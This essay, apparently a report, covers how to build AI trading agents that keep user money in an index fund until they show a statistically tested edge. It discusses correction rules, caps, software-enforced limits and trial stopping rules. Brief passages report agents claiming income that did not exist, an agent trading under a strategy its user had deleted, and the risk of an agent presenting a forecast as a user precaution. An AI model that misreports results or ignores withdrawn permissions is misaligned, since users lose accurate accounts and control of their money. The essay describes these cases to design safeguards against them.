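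The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on character and judgment than on rules, but its guidance here is much the same. Claude should care about a user's long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request, say when a plan seems mistaken, and then respect the user's decision. If a legal activity is dangerous only to the user, Claude should generally lean towards letting them choose.

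Both companies rank instructions from the business that builds a product above those from its users. In a trading app, that business is often the broker, which may reasonably tell the agent to discuss only the investments the broker sells. It could not reasonably tell the agent to hide the cost of trading, because the constitution lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against their basic interests. A broker could still make the warning very short without breaking the rules.

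These documents describe the companies' aims. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A user with spare money, a losing strategy and a clear wish to trade is one such case.

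The Model Spec also requires models to be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. A trading agent needs more than sincerity to meet this requirement, because models tend to be overconfident and an agent can sincerely report an edge it doesn't have. If the expected gain, after allowing for the agent's usual errors, is smaller than the cost of the trade, the truthful answer is that the agent expects the trade to lose money, even if it has found many good reasons to buy.

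The same standard applies when the agent reports its results. If the account finishes its first year 3 percentage points ahead of the index, the user will probably want to add money. The agent should then remind them that it gave itself a 36% chance at the start of finishing the year ahead, even though it expected to lose.

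## How can an agent be built to keep to a default until it has shown an edge?

An overconfident agent won't warn its user about a bad trade, because it expects the trade to make money. A developer can correct for this with ordinary software that keeps the user's money in the default policy until a proposed trade passes a test.

### The decision rule

The agent should depart from the default only if:

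corrected edge − all costs > margin

Even then, the agent should stake no more than a fixed cap. The corrected edge is the agent's estimate of its edge after the software has shrunk that estimate towards zero, based on how earlier estimates turned out.

Suppose a user has $20,000 in an index fund, and the agent predicts that a share will beat the index by 5% over the next three months. The software then checks the trade:

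1. **Correction:** In the past, only about a fifth of the agent's predicted gains appeared, so the corrected edge is 1%.
2. **Costs:** Buying the share and later selling it costs 0.2%. The agent also spent $1.50 on research, which is 0.3% of a $500 stake. That leaves 0.5%.
3. **Margin:** The developer has set a margin of 0.25%, so the trade passes.
4. **Cap:** The agent may stake at most 2.5% of the portfolio, or $500.

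The expected gain is $2.50, although the agent's own estimate was $25 before costs. Taxes could easily exceed that gain. If the agent raised the $500 by selling fund shares that had gained $100, the user would owe $15 now at a 15% tax rate. Some of that tax would have come due later anyway, but the agent should still use new savings instead.

The margin allows for mistakes in the correction. A trade that barely passes has an estimated edge of 3.75% and a corrected edge of 0.75%. It would still break even if only 13% of the predicted gains appeared, rather than the 20% the correction assumes.

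A margin can't replace the correction, though. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) had four models forecast questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, then simulated staking $1 whenever a forecast differed from the price by more than 5 percentage points. The bets lost 4–6% when held until the questions were settled, a loss that could have been bad luck. They lost 11–14% when sold at the next check, usually two days later, and this loss was statistically significant for three of the four models. Prices tended to move further from the model's forecast.

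Tao and colleagues also mixed the forecasts with the market price, but even a mixture with 80% of the weight on the price was slightly less accurate than the price alone. The corrected edge for these models would therefore be close to zero, and the rule would block almost all of their trades.

A very large claimed edge may mean the agent has missed something. In one test question about an album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units. The market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. A developer could make the agent search again or skip the trade whenever its forecast is more than 30 percentage points from the market price.

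The rule is easier to apply to purchases. If an agent holds an open offer of $58 a chair and haggles another supplier down to $56, it knows before it commits that it will save $2 a chair. If the haggling fails, it can still buy at $58.

### How long does it take to show an edge?

The usual test divides the estimated edge by its standard error. The result, called t, should be at least 2. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so:

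years needed = (2 × standard error after one year ÷ true yearly edge)²

In Wang's tests, the median standard error of alpha was 7.2% a year. With that error, an agent with a true alpha of 2% a year would need (2 × 7.2 ÷ 2)², or about 52, years of results for that alpha to be two standard errors above zero. An agent with a true alpha of −2% would have a 39% chance of showing a positive alpha after its first year.

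Investors often express the same idea with the information ratio, which is the average yearly return above the benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. An agent that beats the index by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a ratio of 0.5.

| Information ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
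|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Half of such agents would still be below the threshold after the time in the middle column because of bad luck. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) has similar tables that also allow for correlation between successive returns. If good months tend to follow good months, each month adds less new evidence and the wait is longer.

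Few people will use the same model for even four years, and a new model may not have the same strengths as the old one. Staking more money doesn't speed up the test either. Doubling the stake doubles both the edge and the effect of luck, so the t-statistic stays the same, and a trial with $500 gives as much evidence about an agent's choices as one with $50,000.

### Faster evidence

An agent that makes many independent decisions can show an edge sooner. If each trade has a true edge of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 4%, the t-statistic averages 2 after (2 × 4 ÷ 0.5)², or 256 trades. At five trades a week, that takes about a year.

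But trades often aren't independent. Barton and colleagues found that positions opened on the same day tended to win or lose together, so treating them as independent understated the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.5. An agent whose trades are equally correlated would need about six times as many trades, or 1,600 instead of 256.

A developer can also score each choice against random alternatives, as Wang did with shares from the same industry. On average, the agents' decisions trailed the index by 0.10% over the next five days, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. Even the top of that range would barely cover the cost of buying and selling. The scores also showed a specific weakness in selling, as the shares that the agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days. But scoring single choices doesn't account for how much the agent invests in each one or how much it keeps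 in cash.

Paired trials remove some of the luck by running two versions of an agent through the same period with one difference between them. The developer should first compare two identical versions to see how far apart chance alone can put them. Barton and colleagues did this and found that groups of agents with the same instructions finished about $3,500 apart. In another comparison, changing an agent's schedule by 15 minutes made the difference between losing $88 and gaining $21. An improvement smaller than these gaps could easily be noise.

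A developer can usually find a reason to reject an agent sooner than they can show that it has an edge. For example, they can see from an agent's orders within days that it borrows as much for volatile coins as for less volatile ones, but they need much longer to judge its profits.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the software

A developer can state a limit in the model's prompt, or have other software reject any order that breaks the limit. Studies seem to conflict on whether models obey limits stated in a prompt.

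Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed well a prompt rule to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when market conditions were uncertain or poor. In all six paired runs, the model held less in shares with the rule than without it, by an average of 30 percentage points. The portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points, but returns didn't measurably change. The experiment covered one model and nine assets.

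In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) got a much worse result from GPT-4.1 nano, a small, older model. They prompted it to be conservative and to trade only with a clear edge. Across four Kalshi events, it traded 2,077 contracts and lost $111 of its $4,000. An agent that traded at random traded 83 contracts and lost $5. Both lost 5 or 6 cents per contract, so the model's larger loss came mainly from trading 25 times as much.

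Barton and colleagues required agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange liquidated their position. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they didn't open smaller positions as a result. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of these positions, compared with 1.2% of the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, because the agents that made it tended to be more aggressive.

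Differences between the prompts' instructions can explain these results. Wang's rule was based on a quantity the model could see and control. "Trade only with a clear edge" relies on the model's own estimate of its edge, so an overconfident model can follow the instruction and still trade constantly. The liquidation prompt required a number but included no instructions for using it, and the user's risk setting largely determined how much the agents borrowed.

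An agent can fail to follow even a clear instruction when it conflicts with another one. In the first fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, the user's sliders limited what agents did in response to written strategies. In the second, written strategies often overrode the slider for trading frequency. One agent in that fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. If a user withdraws permission to trade options, the software should block options trades at once, regardless of what remains in the model's notes.

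Software limits work more reliably, but they don't stop an agent from making bad bets. Zhang and colleagues used software to stop agents from putting more than 15% of their account into any one market and to block orders they couldn't afford, but gave advice about bet size only in the prompt. The agents still lost 16–31% on Kalshi. Even within the limit, an agent that loses 15% of its account ten times in a row has only about 20% left.

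Automatic exits can reduce such losses. Barton and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Results would have improved by an average of 39 basis points per position, or $19.50 on a position of $5,000. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The strategy still lost money under all 16 exit rules they tested.

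Software can also fail. During one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their intended automatic exits. The exchange or broker should accept the trade and its exit as a single order, so that one can't go through without the other.

A developer should put important limits in both the prompt and the software. Stating a limit in the prompt lets the model take it into account when planning, and enforcing it in software stops the model from breaking it. The survey *Agentic Trading* also calls for overrides that the model can't bypass, though it notes that researchers have rarely tested such safeguards separately from the rest of an agent.

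The software should also tell the model when it blocks an order. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compared how two models responded to this feedback. One planned much larger positions at first, then cut them sharply after a block. The other was more cautious from the start and broke fewer limits afterwards. A growing number of blocked orders is therefore a useful warning, even if the software stops every bad order.

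### The same forecasts with different stakes

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how much these controls matter for Raven-Agent, the Polymarket agent that lost more when it staked more on larger claimed edges. They replayed its past forecasts and prices under five trading rules.

| Trading rule | Trades | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a claimed edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
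| Same trades, stakes in proportion to the claimed edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 on every claimed edge above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| Filters and caps, $10 a trade | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Filters and caps, up to a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The filters rejected trades when prices were out of date, the model had little confidence, or the market had too few buyers and sellers. The caps limited the stake on each trade, on related contracts, and on the whole portfolio. The full system can also close losing positions and stop opening new ones after a large overall loss, but the replay held every position until the end.

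Stakes based on the claimed edge can become very large. In one live case, the market price implied a 35% chance that crude oil would stay below $100 until the end of March, and Raven-Agent estimated 82%. The full Kelly stake would have been 72.5% of the user's money. Even a quarter of that would have been about 18%, or $1,812 on a $10,000 account. The 2.5% cap in the share example would have limited the stake to $250.

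The evidence that the full system makes money is much weaker. It made only 42 trades, and the same trades with equal stakes lost 4.7%, so the whole gain came from how the system divided its money between trades. One possible reason is that the Kelly rule favours expensive contracts. With a claimed edge of 5 points, it stakes seven times as much on a contract that costs 90 cents as on one that costs 30 cents. Expensive contracts usually win, so staking more on them can look like skill in a short test.

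The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored. Even the forecasts that passed the filters scored 0.258.

Wang, Wang and colleagues report a 95% interval of 3.8% to 30.0% for the full system's return. But they calculated it as if the trades were independent, and the agent often bet on several similar questions. When they added 90 earlier trades and staked $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%, so the gain could have been luck.

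### Making inaction the normal outcome

Models are often bad at recognising when they shouldn't act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of everyday tasks, such as managing files and bookings. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half.

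Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at refraining from acting. Some noticed a problem only after acting, for example by cancelling a flight before checking whether they could book another. None of the tasks involved deciding whether a trade was worthwhile, but a trading agent could make the same mistake by selling an index fund before checking that it can buy the share it wants. The software should check the whole plan before it sells anything.

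A developer can also give the model fewer choices. *Recasting Volatility Control as a Routing Problem* (2026) describes a design in which the model can answer only "hold" or "switch", and must pick from a fixed list if it switches. If the reply is invalid, ordinary software makes the decision. For a savings account, an invalid or missing reply should leave the money in the index fund, not in cash.

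### Trials and stopping rules

An agent can start by trading with pretend money, which catches gross mistakes at no risk. But simulations usually overstate an agent's performance, partly because, as Zhang and colleagues found, real orders often fail when nobody will trade at the agent's price. Barton and colleagues also estimate that prices had to move about twice as far in their simulator as on the real exchange before a position was liquidated. An agent that loses money in such a simulation probably has no edge, but one that makes money still needs a trial with a small amount of real money.

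A good trial result isn't enough to justify a much larger stake. Before the main Kalshi test, an early version of Grok 4.20 traded real money for 23 days and gained 10.9%, without falling more than 4.1% from its peak. It then lost 20% in the 57-day test, so a user who had added money after the first result would have lost more.

Before the trial starts, the user and the developer should agree on when to end it. One sensible rule is to stop if the account falls 10 percentage points behind the index fund.

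Any rule that stops an agent for falling too far behind the index will stop some good agents. Suppose an agent's lead over the index follows a random walk, growing by 5 points a year on average with a standard deviation of 10 points a year. The agent still has a 37% chance of ever falling 10 points behind. An agent with no edge and the same standard deviation has a 62% chance of falling that far behind within four years.

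Checking too often causes the opposite problem, because an agent with no edge gets more chances to look good. Barton and colleagues recalculated one p-value as data arrived and saw it go from 0.0067 to 0.19 and back down to 0.0277. Checking ten times at regular intervals with the usual 5% test raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. In about half of those cases, the agent will seem better than the default.

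In prediction markets, an agent can test for an edge by checking whether a betting account has reached 20 times its starting value. If prices are correct, the chance that the account ever does so is at most 1 in 20, however often the agent checks. The agent can run this test on a simulated account that takes larger risks than the user's real one. But if contracts cost 50 cents and the true probability is 55%, an account that follows the Kelly rule grows by about 0.5% per bet, so it would take roughly 600 bets to pass the test.

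### Showing the default beside the agent

The agent's report to its user should show what the same deposits, made on the same dates, would have earned in the default. After six months of a $1,000 trial, it might look like this:

| | Agent | Index fund |
|---|---|---|
| Value after costs | $1,043 | $1,061 |
| Costs already deducted | $14 | $0.25 |
| Average share of money in the stock market | 55% | 100% |

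If the yearly gap between the two has a standard deviation of 10 points, luck alone would typically move the six-month gap by about $70. The report should say so, because users could otherwise read too much into an $18 difference. Wang recommends asking for an agent's alpha and the share of its money held in stocks. Tao and colleagues recommend showing the market price's accuracy beside a model's.

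The figures should come from the broker's records, because some agents that Barton and colleagues studied reported income from payments that didn't exist in the simulation. The software should also record the trades it blocked and what those trades would have earned. If the blocked trades would have done well over hundreds of independent decisions, the correction or the margin may be too strict.

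### Could the rule block a real edge?

The most serious objection is that an agent with a real edge might never get to use it. An agent with an information ratio of 0.5 would make its user richer, but most users would replace it long before 16 years had passed.

The cost of waiting for agents to show an edge depends on how many of them have one. Suppose one agent in ten has an alpha of 2% and the other nine have an alpha of −2.3%, the average in Wang's tests. On accounts of $10,000, keeping all ten in the index fund costs one user $200 a year and saves each of the others $230. If half of the agents had an edge, the total cost and total savings would be almost equal.

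The decision rule also lets an agent trade before it reaches t = 2, provided the expected gain is positive after correction and costs. A good reason to expect an edge can justify a milder correction from the start. For example, an agent bidding for an excavator that the user's mechanic has inspected can rely on the inspection without first collecting years of auction results. Wang advises developers to supply the edge themselves, for instance from private data or a tested signal, and let the agent carry out the strategy.

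Caps can also make good bets too small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their 15% cap, using the example of a contract that costs 60 cents when the true probability is 90%. The Kelly rule would stake 75% of the account, which would typically grow by 25% per bet, compared with 7% under the cap. But if the true probability is only 60%, staking 75% typically loses 27% of the account per bet, while staking 15% loses less than 1%. It is therefore sensible to start with a low cap, which the developer can raise as evidence of an edge builds up.

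### What if the default is wrong?

An agent should have to show an edge only when it departs from the default because of a forecast. When it suggests a change because of the user's circumstances or posted prices, the check should be whether its facts are right. For example, it shouldn't have to show that it can beat the market before it suggests moving a house deposit from an index fund to a savings account, or switching to a cheaper fund.

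An agent could misuse this exception by presenting a forecast as a precaution for the user. Wang's agents sold most of their shares during the 2020 crash, and a model could easily describe such a sale as reducing risk. The software can guard against this by requiring the agent to name which fact about the user has changed. A new job, a child or an earlier retirement date is a reason to review the default, but a fall in the market usually isn't. If the fall shows that the user can't bear as much risk as they thought, they should choose a new split between shares and safer assets themselves, and the agent should then use the new split as the default.
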